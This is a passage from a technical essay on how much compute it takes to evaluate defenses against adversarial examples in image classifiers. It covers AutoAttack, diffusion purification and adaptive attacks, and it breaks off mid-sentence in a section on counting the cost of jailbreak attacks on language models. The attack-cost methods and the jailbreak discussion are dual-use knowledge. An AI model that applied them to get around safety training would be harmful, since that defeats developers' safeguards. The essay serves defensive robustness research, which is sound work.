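The two comparisons give different results partly because AutoAttack stops attacking a point once it is broken, and a minimum-norm attack can't. A point that breaks at 7/255 might also break at 5/255, and the curve is based on the smaller value, so the minimum-norm ensemble uses as many passes on a weak model as on a strong one. On the model with no robust accuracy, AutoAttack took 192 passes per point under ℓ∞, against 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 for the ensemble's tiers.

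In return, one run of the ensemble covers every radius, while AutoAttack must be rerun for each. For example, a model might have 68% robust accuracy at the standard radius, 80% at a smaller one, and 50% and 30% at two larger ones. By the cost line, AutoAttack would need about 6,700 passes per point for the standard radius alone, about 11,600 for the standard radius and the 50% one, and 22,400 for all four. The 12,000-pass ensemble needs nearly twice as many passes as AutoAttack for one radius, about the same number for two, and about half as many for four.

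An evaluator who needs only one radius could run the ensemble and drop each point once its distance falls within that radius. Robust accuracy at that radius would be exactly the same, since later attacks can't undo a break. With the 4,000-pass tier and the model above, the points that stay robust would account for 2,720 passes per test point, averaged over the whole test set, and the broken points would add at most another 1,280. Scionis and colleagues didn't try this variant, but on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models it should take far fewer passes than AutoAttack and give a robust accuracy within a few tenths of a point of AutoAttack's.

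### Rejecting a weak defense at 4,000 passes

An ensemble keeps the smallest distance it has found for each image, so more passes can only lower a model's measured curve. Suppose an evaluator has tested an established defense at 12,000 passes and a candidate on the same images at 4,000. If the candidate's curve is already lower at every radius, the evaluator can stop, because another 8,000 passes can't raise it.

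Scionis and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞: an established defense trained with extra synthetic images, and a candidate trained to resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. At 8/255, the established model has 66.7% robust accuracy after 12,000 passes per image, while the candidate has 36.0% after 4,000. The candidate's curve is also lower everywhere else. Stopping its evaluation at 4,000 passes per image takes at most 4 million passes on 1,000 images, instead of 12 million.

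They conclude that the candidate is less robust at every radius, which goes a little too far, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it. The evaluator knows for certain only that the candidate would rank lower in the 12,000-pass test. This distinction hardly matters when the gap is 30 points, but it could when the gap is one point.

The rule also works with other ensembles. At a single radius, an evaluator can apply it to AutoAttack after the first attack, which takes at most 200 passes per point. The candidate ended at 35.5% under AutoAttack, so the first attack alone would very probably have brought it below the established model's 66.5%. The tiers are worth the extra compute when the evaluator wants to reject a defense over the whole curve.

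The shortcut can rule out a candidate but can't confirm that one is robust. If a candidate looks better after 4,000 passes, the evaluator knows only that 4,000 passes of these attacks didn't break it. If the curves cross or lie close together, the evaluator has to extend the run.

### What the fixed budget leaves out

The tiers don't include the passes used to build them. Under ℓ∞ the pool has 60 possible runs (four attacks, counting the two losses separately, with 15 runs each), and recording them takes 60,000 passes per image. With 1,000 images and 17 models, that is about a billion passes, or 85 full tests at the top tier. If a curve uses 33,000 fewer passes per point than it would with AutoAttack, the savings offset the building passes after about 30 models. Scionis and colleagues have released the ensembles, so other evaluators don't need to repeat this work unless they want to rebuild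 them with new attacks. Even then, a new attack needs only its own runs, because the old recordings remain valid.

The optimality score compares an attack only with the best attack in the pool. If every attack in the pool fails on a defense in the same way, an ensemble can score close to 100% and still greatly overestimate the model's robustness. In AttackBench, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scores 95.8 under ℓ∞ on the k-winners-take-all defense, but long runs of Square Attack, which AttackBench leaves out, broke many more images on that defense than AutoAttack did.

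Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool, which is also gradient-only, doesn't faithfully test defenses that mask their gradients. They say that anyone can add other kinds of attacks, because the method needs only a distance for each image. Even if Square Attack were added to the pool, it might not get into the ensemble, because each run is capped at 1,000 passes and nearly all the training models are adversarially trained. The same conditions would have kept it out of AutoAE's ensemble. An evaluator who uses the tiers on an unfamiliar defense should therefore add the Square Attack check from the last section.

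## ImageNet and defenses that are slow to run

One pass through a large ImageNet model can take about twenty times the computation of a pass through a small one, and some defenses run a network a hundred times to classify a single image. To save compute, evaluators usually attack fewer images or run a weaker attack. Using fewer images adds random error in either direction, while a weaker attack makes the defense look more robust than it is.

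### Nine classes out of a thousand

One 100-step Auto-PGD run towards each of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes would take about 200,000 passes per surviving image, 20 times as many as all of AutoAttack. Even a single run of untargeted FAB needs more computation when there are more classes, because at every step it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class, which requires the gradient of every class score. Croce and Hein point out that this table of gradients, the Jacobian, grows in proportion to the number of classes.

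An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 150,528 pixel values. With 1,000 classes, its Jacobian holds about 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes in single precision, compared with about 31,000 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. At one backward pass per class, a 100-step run of untargeted FAB on ImageNet would take 100,000 backward passes. Nine targeted runs take 900, because each follows only the difference between two class scores. The targeted runs don't seem to weaken the attack. On 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models, they reduced accuracy further than untargeted FAB with five restarts.

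The remaining risk is choosing the wrong nine classes. AutoAttack picks the nine with the highest scores on the original image, but a class with a lower score can be easier to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by estimated distance instead. For each wrong class *j* and correct class *y*, with scores *z*, the estimate is

$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert}$$

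The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. Suppose the correct class leads "truck" by 2, and that lead can shrink by 1 per unit of distance. It leads "teapot" by 6, and that lead can shrink by 6 per unit. Truck has the higher score, but teapot is half as far away. For a linear classifier under the ℓ2 distance, the formula gives the exact distance. Melamed and colleagues tested it under ℓ∞, where it is only a guide.

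MALT computes the estimate for the 100 highest-scoring classes and runs targeted Auto-PGD towards the nearest nine. It broke some images by targeting classes ranked as low as 18th and 52nd by score. On five robust ImageNet models, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and one to three more out of 5,000. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 gave the same robust accuracy on the one model where the team tried it.

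MALT takes 1,900 passes per surviving image, compared with AutoAttack's 9,727, and ran about five times as fast on ImageNet. AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD runs take 1,800 passes, so the whole speedup comes from omitting the other three attacks. MALT can omit them without breaking fewer images on these models because it chooses target classes better. It has no gradient-free attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of a defense that masks its gradients.

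### What a full run costs

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports running times for AutoAttack on a single V100, a data-center GPU from 2017. The only ImageNet model timed was a ResNet-18, a small network, which took 1.6 hours. One CIFAR-10 model took 11.8 hours.

These times make it possible to estimate the compute needed for larger models. The total computation is AutoAttack's number of passes (about 200 for each correctly classified image and another 9,527 for each survivor, as before) times the size of the network in multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each). The network sizes below are the standard figures for these architectures.

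| Model | Test images | Billion multiply-adds per pass | Robust accuracy | Total passes | Hours on one V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 5,000 | 1.8 | 25.3% | 12.6 million | 1.6 (measured) |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 5.2 | 62.8% | 61.6 million | 11.8 (measured) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5,000 | 4.1 | 30% (assumed) | 14.9 million | 2 to 4 (estimated) |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 5,000 | 34.5 | 59.9% | 29.3 million | 37 to 72 (estimated) |

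Swin-L, a large vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network of similar robustness, take nearly the same computation per pass. The estimates are ranges because the WideResNet ran about twice as many multiply-adds per second as the ResNet-18. A newer GPU would be several times faster.

An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, but a pass through a ResNet-50 takes less computation than a pass through the WideResNet. The ResNet shrinks the image in its first few layers, while the WideResNet keeps it at full resolution for a third of the network. Attacking Swin-L takes about 17 times as much computation as attacking the ResNet-50. Each pass takes more computation because Swin-L is a larger network. It also takes twice as many passes because Swin-L is more robust, so more of its images go through all four attacks.

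The Swin-L estimate is still below the more than 100 hours that Pan and colleagues measured for each of the two top CIFAR-10 models, although their GPU may have been different. ImageNet tests look practical mainly because evaluators use at most a tenth of the 50,000 validation images. On all 50,000, Swin-L would take 15 to 30 days. MALT would take 3 to 6 days, assuming the 5.18-fold speedup that Melamed and colleagues measured on this model.

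Memory also limits attack speed on larger GPUs. Scionis and colleagues used a GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory and attacked most CIFAR-10 models in batches of 500 images, but the ImageNet models in batches of 100 to 250.

### How many images are enough?

Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, Croce and colleagues use a fixed set of 5,000 for RobustBench, and Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 again in 2026. If a model's robust accuracy on a very large test set would be *p*, the standard error of the figure measured on *n* random images is

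$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images, 0.7 for 5,000 and 0.2 for 50,000. The measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so a model measured at 50% on 1,000 images could have a true robust accuracy of 47% or 53%.

The random choices within the attacks matter much less than the choice of images. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack on the ResNet-18 with four random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of 0.01 points. Sampling 5,000 images gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for the same model, roughly 60 times as large. Repeating the attacks on the same images therefore reveals almost nothing about the main source of error.

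Many gaps between ranked models are no larger than these errors. In Melamed and colleagues' tests, five of the most robust ImageNet models had 59.90%, 58.88%, 57.96%, 56.56% and 56.52% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The first three gaps are between 0.9 and 1.4 points, or one to two standard errors of a single measurement. The last is 0.04 points, or two images out of 5,000. Croce and colleagues found that changing only the version of the image-processing software moved a model's accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.16 points, or eight images.

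In the 1,000-image tests by Scionis and colleagues, the top three ImageNet models scored 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%, which is too close to rank them from the totals alone.

#### Testing models on the same images

The standard error of one model overstates the uncertainty in a comparison if both models face the same images. A set that happens to contain many easy images raises both scores, and most of that luck cancels in the difference. Only the images on which exactly one of the two models survives affect the gap. If these are a share *q* of the images, and the gap is small, then

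$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{gap}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

If the two top models above disagree on 10% of the 5,000 images, the standard error of their gap is 0.45 points. Their gap of 1.02 points is more than two standard errors, so it is probably real. If evaluators had tested the models on separate random samples, the standard error would have been about 1 point, and the same gap would have been weak evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 shared images and the same 10% disagreement, the standard error would also be about 1 point.

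The AutoAE results on the full validation set fit this. When Liu, Peng and Tang used all 50,000 images instead of 5,000, the figures for the two models that had swapped ranks each fell by more than 0.3 points, but the gap between them changed by only 0.06 points.

Croce and colleagues publish which 5,000 images they used, so anyone can make paired comparisons. Results from different subsets are much harder to compare. Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy on an ImageNet model by Engstrom and colleagues, while Scionis and colleagues measured 32.2% on what appears to be the same model with the same attacks and radius. The 4.6-point gap is a little over two standard errors for two separate samples of 1,000, which is rather large for chance, so differences in image processing may have contributed.

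#### A weaker attack on more images

An evaluator can also run an attack that needs far fewer passes per image on many more images. For one of their analyses, Croce and colleagues used only targeted Auto-PGD with three target classes and 20 steps each, which takes 120 passes for each image that survives. The results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. Attacking all 50,000 validation images this way takes at most 6 million passes. The full AutoAttack on 1,000 images can take up to 9.7 million, and its standard error at 50% accuracy is 1.6 points.

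For an ordinary adversarially trained model, the lower-compute attack would therefore probably give the more accurate figure. But the analysis used CIFAR-10 models, and an attack that tries only three target classes may miss more adversarial examples on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. As with A³, the evaluator can estimate the error by running the full ensemble on a few hundred of the images that survive the lower-compute attack.

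Xie and colleagues built CC1M, a test set of a million images from a collection of captioned web pictures. Running AutoAttack on Swin-L with that many images would take 10 to 20 months on one V100, and their new individual attacks are meant to make tests of that size practical. They report a significant gap between the robustness of adversarially trained models on CC1M and on the much smaller ImageNet test set. Sampling error explains at most part of the gap, because the pictures also come from a different source. A larger sample of ImageNet photographs would not have shown how the models perform on other kinds of photographs.

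### Randomized defenses

Against defenses that randomize each classification, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at every step, as the first section described, so that the noise doesn't misdirect the attack. With *r* for one draw of the noise, this average estimates the gradient of the expected loss:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(x, y; r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \nabla_x L(x, y; r_k)$$

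Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws. Using 20 draws reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, but takes 20 times as many passes.

Croce and Hein therefore changed the ensemble for randomized defenses. They replaced the nine targeted Auto-PGD runs with a single untargeted run. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes, and they cut it from 5,000 iterations to 1,000 to save time. They dropped FAB because it returns images on or very near the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the noise can restore the right answer. The cost per image is now:

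| Attack | Steps | Passes per step | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Square Attack | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| **Total** | | | **28,000** |

Despite the cuts, the total is almost three times the 9,727 passes of the standard version. The evaluator also can't skip an image after one successful attack, because the model may classify the same altered image correctly on the next draw of the noise. For each test image, Croce and Hein keep the altered version that the model misclassified most often in five tries. That requires running every attack on every image, so a weak randomized defense takes as much compute to test as a strong one.

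Their results justify the extra computation needed to average gradients. They attacked nine models with randomized defenses and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported on all of them, by more than 10 points on seven. Square Attack was much less useful. On one ensemble of noisy networks, it alone left 78.61% accuracy, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 48.81%, even though Square Attack takes 71% of the passes. An evaluator with a small compute budget for such a defense should probably run Auto-PGD first.

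One defense, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, was so slow that Croce and Hein attacked only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and left out Square Attack. The defense's robust accuracy still fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. They avoided most of the computation for another defense, which had three versions that refined the image with 0, 1 or 10 random steps before classifying it. They attacked the version with no refinement, without averaging, and then tested the same altered images on the other two. The 10-step version's robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.92%. Images that fool the simple version of a defense often fool the slow version too, and testing them on the slow version takes only a few runs.

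### Purifying the image with a diffusion model

This kind of refinement takes much more compute when the defense is diffusion purification. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The defense adds noise to the image to try to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* follows the settings of DiffPure, the best-known defense of this type, and uses 100 denoising steps per image.

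An attacker who wants the exact gradient must backpropagate through all 100 denoising steps. A plain backward pass stores the activations for every step, which takes 100 times the memory of a single step. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purification defense, avoids this with gradient checkpointing. Checkpointing stores only a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This greatly reduces memory use but requires a second forward pass for each denoising step.

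*ADBM* attacks each image with 200 steps of PGD and averages 20 gradients at each. At 100 denoising steps, the cost for one image is up to

$$200 \times 20 \times 100 \times 3 = 1{,}200{,}000 \text{ passes}$$

where the 3 stands for two forward passes and one backward pass. These are passes through the diffusion model, and the classifier adds comparatively few. AutoAttack takes less than a hundredth as many for an image that survives all four attacks. Evaluations of diffusion purification commonly use only 512 test images, which would still take up to 614 million passes, ten times as many as the WideResNet's test on 10,000 images. With 512 images, the standard error is about 2.2 points at 50% robust accuracy.

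#### What cheaper gradients miss

The simplest way to save passes is to run the purifier forward but treat its output as equal to its input in the backward pass. This method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), needs no backward pass through the diffusion model. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared it with full-gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The purification defense GDMP had 75.59% robust accuracy under BPDA and 24.06% under the full-gradient attack. BPDA therefore overestimated robust accuracy by more than 50 points, an error that no choice of test images could have corrected.

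Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack broke fewer images than PGD with averaged gradients (PGD+EOT) on diffusion-based defenses. A good result under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a purifier is robust, even though AutoAttack is the standard test for ordinary classifiers. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) tests its defense under both attacks and notes that evaluations usually report the worst case. It also tests the defense with PGD+EOT on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255.

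Evaluators still have to decide how many gradients to average and how many denoising steps to follow. *ADBM* reports that using more than 200 attack steps or averaging more than 20 gradients did not break more images. In its evaluation with 100 denoising steps, DiffPure had 45.83% robust accuracy under one denoising method and 41.21% under a faster one. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) used much less computation to evaluate its own defense, DiffAP, averaging 5 gradients through 5 denoising steps each. That is 25 denoising steps per attack step, compared with 2,000 for *ADBM*'s attack on a 100-step purifier.

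The shorter attack may be adequate if the defense takes few denoising steps. But averaging 5 gradients instead of 20 doubles the noise in the attack's direction, and *ADBM* found only that 20 are enough, not that 5 are. DiffAP's results would be easier to trust if the paper's attack had reached a similar plateau, for example by giving the same robust accuracy with 10 and 20 averaged gradients.

An evaluator with a fixed budget could run the short attack on every image first, then run the full-gradient attack only on the images that the short attack doesn't reliably break. An image would count as reliably broken if the short attack succeeds on nearly all of, say, 20 fresh draws of the noise. If the short attack broke half the images, this would nearly halve the compute. It would also show how many images the short attack missed, which is more useful than the robust accuracy under either attack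 alone.

### Defenses that optimize while they classify

Other defenses adjust the input or the model's own parameters for each image, usually by running an optimization loop. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) puts the extra computation at 2 to 500 times that of the underlying model. An attack needs the same multiple of computation on every forward pass. At the top of the range, the WideResNet's 11.8-hour AutoAttack run would take about eight months, not counting the extra time needed to backpropagate through the loop.

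*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) tested nine of these defenses with stronger attacks than their inventors had used. Five had robust accuracies well below 50%, lower than ordinary robust models of moderate size. Four of the nine made an already robust underlying model less robust, and others brought only small gains for a large increase in computation. Comparing the defended model with the underlying one is a useful check. If the defended model has higher measured accuracy, the evaluator needs to know whether the defense stopped the attack or only made it harder to run.

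One way to test a slow defense with less compute is to attack the model without the defense, then test the resulting images on the defended model. The evaluator then runs the defense only once per image instead of once per attack step. If the images still fool the model, the defense has failed, but if they don't, the evaluator has learned little, because an attack that takes the defense into account might have succeeded.

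*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) treats long attack time as part of the defense and tries to increase it. This makes attacking many images at once less practical, but an attacker may need only one misclassified image, and 1.2 million passes for a single image is feasible. An evaluator who wants a standard error of 1 point at 50% robust accuracy needs 2,500 images, or up to 3 billion passes.

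## Which robustness claims are tested thoroughly and which are not

Most of the slow defenses in the last section can't appear on the RobustBench leaderboard. Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the image is generally not zero. A model that rounds its input to a few levels has a zero gradient almost everywhere. An evaluator then needs a gradient-free attack, which is usually weaker, or a substitute gradient designed for that defense.
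- The forward pass is deterministic. Random noise makes the gradients less reliable and changes what robust accuracy means.
- The model doesn't run an optimization loop while it classifies. Computing a gradient through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Only the last condition is mainly about compute. The others exclude groups of defenses for which Croce and colleagues know of no standard attack that works across the whole group. They admit that the conditions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable results on fewer models. They plan to relax the conditions if reliable standard tests appear.

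A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the team can share privately. Teams that don't share the model can get a temporary entry by running AutoAttack themselves, but Croce and colleagues mark the result as unverified and may remove it later. If a defense's inventors never release the model or the code, outsiders can test only a reconstruction, if they test anything. Public code often doesn't help either, since most of what the *AutoAdvExBench* team tried would not run.

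### What the leaderboard covers

The leaderboard tests models at one radius per dataset and distance. On CIFAR-10, the radius is 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. On CIFAR-100 it is 8/255 and on ImageNet 4/255, both under ℓ∞. In 2021, these four lists had 63, 18, 14 and 6 entries, so more than three fifths were for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞.

In May 2026, the package page that Croce and colleagues maintain for RobustBench listed 75 defended CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, from 45 papers and code releases. The most robust had 73.71% robust accuracy. No listed publication date is later than 2024, and the page's latest news item is from May 2022. The full leaderboard has somewhat more models than the package, so it may include newer ones. Still, 45 is small compared with the more than 3,000 papers that Croce and colleagues had counted in the field by 2021, although many of those papers don't propose defenses.

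Models listed on RobustBench get far more attention than the rest. AutoAE's 45 defenses and the 105 models in the constraint relaxation tests came from there, because its models are easy to download and have published results to beat. Croce and colleagues warned in 2021 that most new attacks were tested on the same two models. On one of them, Mądry and colleagues' original defense, the best attack was only 0.03 points ahead of the second best, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing new about that model's robustness from another attack.

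RobustBench also has a warning for models that meet the conditions but whose robustness AutoAttack still overestimates. It flags a model if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, since a gradient-free attack shouldn't do better than attacks with full access to the model. The check needs no extra passes because AutoAttack already includes Square Attack. In 2021 it flagged only the k-winners-take-all defense. The warning misses defenses that resist both kinds of attack for reasons unrelated to robustness.

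### One radius and one distance

Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten radii. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 moved at least five places in the ranking as the radius changed. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

Some of the change in model rankings between radii means little. At a very small radius, the ranking mostly follows accuracy on unaltered images, and at a very large one, nearly every model's robust accuracy is close to zero. At the standard ℓ2 radius, five of the 20 models have between 64.2% and 65.8% robust accuracy, a range about as wide as one standard error with 1,000 images, so a handful of images can move a model several places.

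To rank models without choosing a radius, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with an imaginary best defense. For every image, they take the largest distance that any model in the group withstood. The robustness curve for those distances is the defense frontier. If ε with the subscript def is the radius at which the frontier reaches zero, a model's score is

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}} \rho_{\text{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

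The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares a model's distances with the frontier's, which are the largest for each image. Suppose two images break at distances 4 and 6 on one model and at 2 and 10 on another. The frontier's distances are 4 and 10, so the models score 10/14 = 71% and 12/14 = 86%. The second model scores higher, but at a radius of 3 one of its images breaks, while both of the first model's hold. DOI averages over all radii so that the evaluator doesn't have to choose one, but this includes radii the evaluator may not care about.

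The distance matters more than the radius. Here are the ranks of six CIFAR-10 models, out of 20, by this score:

| Model | Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 1 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 9 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| C11 (same network type as C10) | ℓ2 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 15 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

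The best model under ℓ∞ is in the bottom half under every other distance. Under AutoAttack, C6 has 66.5% robust accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ radius but only 9.1% at the ℓ1 radius of 12, where C8 has 52.0%. These gaps are much too large to be sampling error. C6's weakness against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot is not apparent from its leaderboard figure.

Even C6's first place depends on the method. C6 has a larger area under its curve than C4 and C19, but AutoAttack at 8/255 ranks both above it, at 67.8% each, so C6's curve must cross theirs at some other radius. ImageNet rankings are more stable. Of the ten models, the same five rank in the top five under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and four of those five also do under ℓ∞.

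Leaderboards leave these distances out mostly because the field hasn't agreed to test them, not because of compute. Running the 12,000-pass ensemble for all four distances on 1,000 images takes 48 million passes, while AutoAttack takes about 72 million for one distance and one radius on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the most robust model. Using fewer images would increase the sampling error of the ℓ0 and ℓ1 results, but a gap like the one between 9.1% and 52.0% would still be obvious.

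### Testing by hand

When the standard test doesn't suit a defense, researchers have to design an adaptive attack. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, few defense papers tried this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In the same paper, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined from three leading machine-learning conferences, although almost all of the defense papers had included adaptive attacks.

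*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-evaluates thirteen defenses. The papers proposing them had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. For each defense, the researchers read the paper and code, guessed why the original test might have failed, built an attack based on that guess and revised it when it didn't work. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses.

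Yao and colleagues' search tool and the language-model agents in *AutoAdvExBench* have since automated part of the work of designing attacks for specific defenses. Newer agents may do better, but the best agent in 2025 failed to break four out of five research defenses, so surviving its attacks doesn't show that a defense is robust.

Researchers' limited time also affects which defenses get adaptive evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues chose papers accepted at major conferences, picked only one of any two that seemed likely to fail in the same way, and could get the code for all thirteen. A defense in an obscure paper without code would not meet these conditions. RobustBench uses a standard test for the same reason, and its package page calls adaptive evaluations very useful but "very time-consuming".

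### A defense that did well under AutoAttack

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a 2024 defense by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions from several of its layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, rescales the predictions and then uses one of the highest scores for each class instead of the average. The paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. It also reported that unlimited attacks on the model produced pictures resembling the target class, which usually suggests that a model's gradients are meaningful.

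In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the models with the official code because the defense's strongest models were not public. AutoAttack reduced the retrained models' accuracy to 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, consistent with the figures in the defense's code repository. The team's own attacks reduced it to 10.9% and 13.6%.

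The intermediate steps help separate the effect of compute from the effect of the attack. The pass counts below are estimates from the published settings, with each gradient counted as two passes.

| Attack | Passes per image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | up to 9,727 (standard version) | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 1,000 | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, but made on a copy that averages the votes | about 1,000 | 32.6% | 22.2% |
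| PGD with up to 400 steps, up to 100 gradients averaged per step and a better loss | up to 80,000 | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Auto-PGD on the copy, 100 steps, 100 gradients per step | 20,000 | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Same, starting with a larger radius | 20,000 | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| Same, 1,000 steps | 200,000 | 13.8% | 15.9% |

The attack uses a copy of the model that replaces CrossMax with a plain average. CrossMax had been masking the gradients, so images made on the copy fooled the real model far more often than images made on the model itself. With a tenth of AutoAttack's passes, attacking the copy produced 57% of the total drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100. Most of the remaining drop came from attacks that averaged many gradients, which is necessary because the defense is random. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps took ten times the passes but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10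 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. With only 100 test images, differences that small could be chance.

This defense takes a single forward pass through an ordinary network, so anyone who could run AutoAttack on it could also have run the attack that cut its accuracy to 32.6%. RobustBench would not have accepted the defense because it is randomized, and AutoAttack warns users when a model breaks one of the leaderboard's conditions.

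A test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which takes little compute, could also have revealed the problem. It replaces the model's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the paper's own attack. An attack that fails this test must be too weak, because an adversarial example exists. The original attack passed only 60% of the time.

An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation had a bug. Their attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output, so the total change could be ten times larger than the allowed radius. Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug. The team now saves the altered images to disk and checks them with a separate program. Hand-made attacks need this check more than AutoAttack does, because far fewer people run them.

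### Is compute the obstacle, or the wrong attack?

Tramèr and colleagues blame weak evaluations on the choice of attack method more than on too little compute. Only one of the themes they draw from their thirteen attacks includes using enough steps or restarts. That theme applies to five of the thirteen defenses, but it also covers choosing a different algorithm, so even those five are not clear cases of too little compute. Changes such as using a better loss or attacking the part of the defense that mattered broke the other eight. Croce and Hein's results are consistent with this, since AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than nearly all the published figures with a roughly average compute budget.

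Compute matters most when the right attack needs a lot of it, as the full-gradient attack on diffusion purification does. On the k-winners-take-all defense, Croce and colleagues had to run Square Attack 30 times, using 150,000 queries for each surviving image, to get robust accuracy well below AutoAttack's figure. Square Attack was already a good choice for this defense, and running a gradient attack for as long would probably have achieved much less.

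To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs four measurements: the original attack and the improved attack, each with a small and a large budget. For *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* on CIFAR-10, three of the four exist:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the full defense | 54.0% | no figure |
| Attack on the simplified copy | 32.6% | 10.9% |

If a long attack on the full defense also brought accuracy close to 11%, more compute alone would have been enough. Zhang and colleagues plot the loss of an attack on the full defense and find that the attack has trouble converging, which suggests that a longer run would not bring accuracy that low. Zimmermann's test could provide the same evidence without a successful new attack. An evaluator would run the original attack on the modified model with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. If the pass rate rises towards 100%,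 the original test lacked compute, and if it stays at 60%, the test used the wrong attack.

A survey could show whether the original tests of broken defenses more often used too few passes or the wrong attacks. For each broken defense, it would record the number of passes in the original test and the fewest passes the new attack needs to cause most of the drop in measured robustness. If the new attacks usually need no more passes than the old ones, as with *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, larger budgets would not have fixed the original tests. The survey would still miss defenses that nobody has tried to break, which may well be the ones that are slow to run.

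Current evidence suggests that for defenses that are quick to run, the main problem is testing with the wrong attack, not with too little compute. For slow defenses, the two problems are hard to separate, because designing an attack means trying many ideas and each trial takes a lot of compute. One PGD run of 500 steps on 100 images takes 100,000 passes on an ordinary network, while a full-gradient attack on a 100-step purifier takes up to 120 million. A researcher who can test a dozen ideas in an afternoon on the ordinary network may have to wait days for one result on the purifier. Needing this much compute therefore also makes it less likely that anyone will find the right attack.

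### Counting the cost of attacks on language models

Evaluators of language models face a similar problem, but often count costs less carefully. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Papers usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that this treats very unequal attacks as equal and measure floating-point operations instead. For a model with *N* parameters that processes *L* tokens (pieces of text), they estimate

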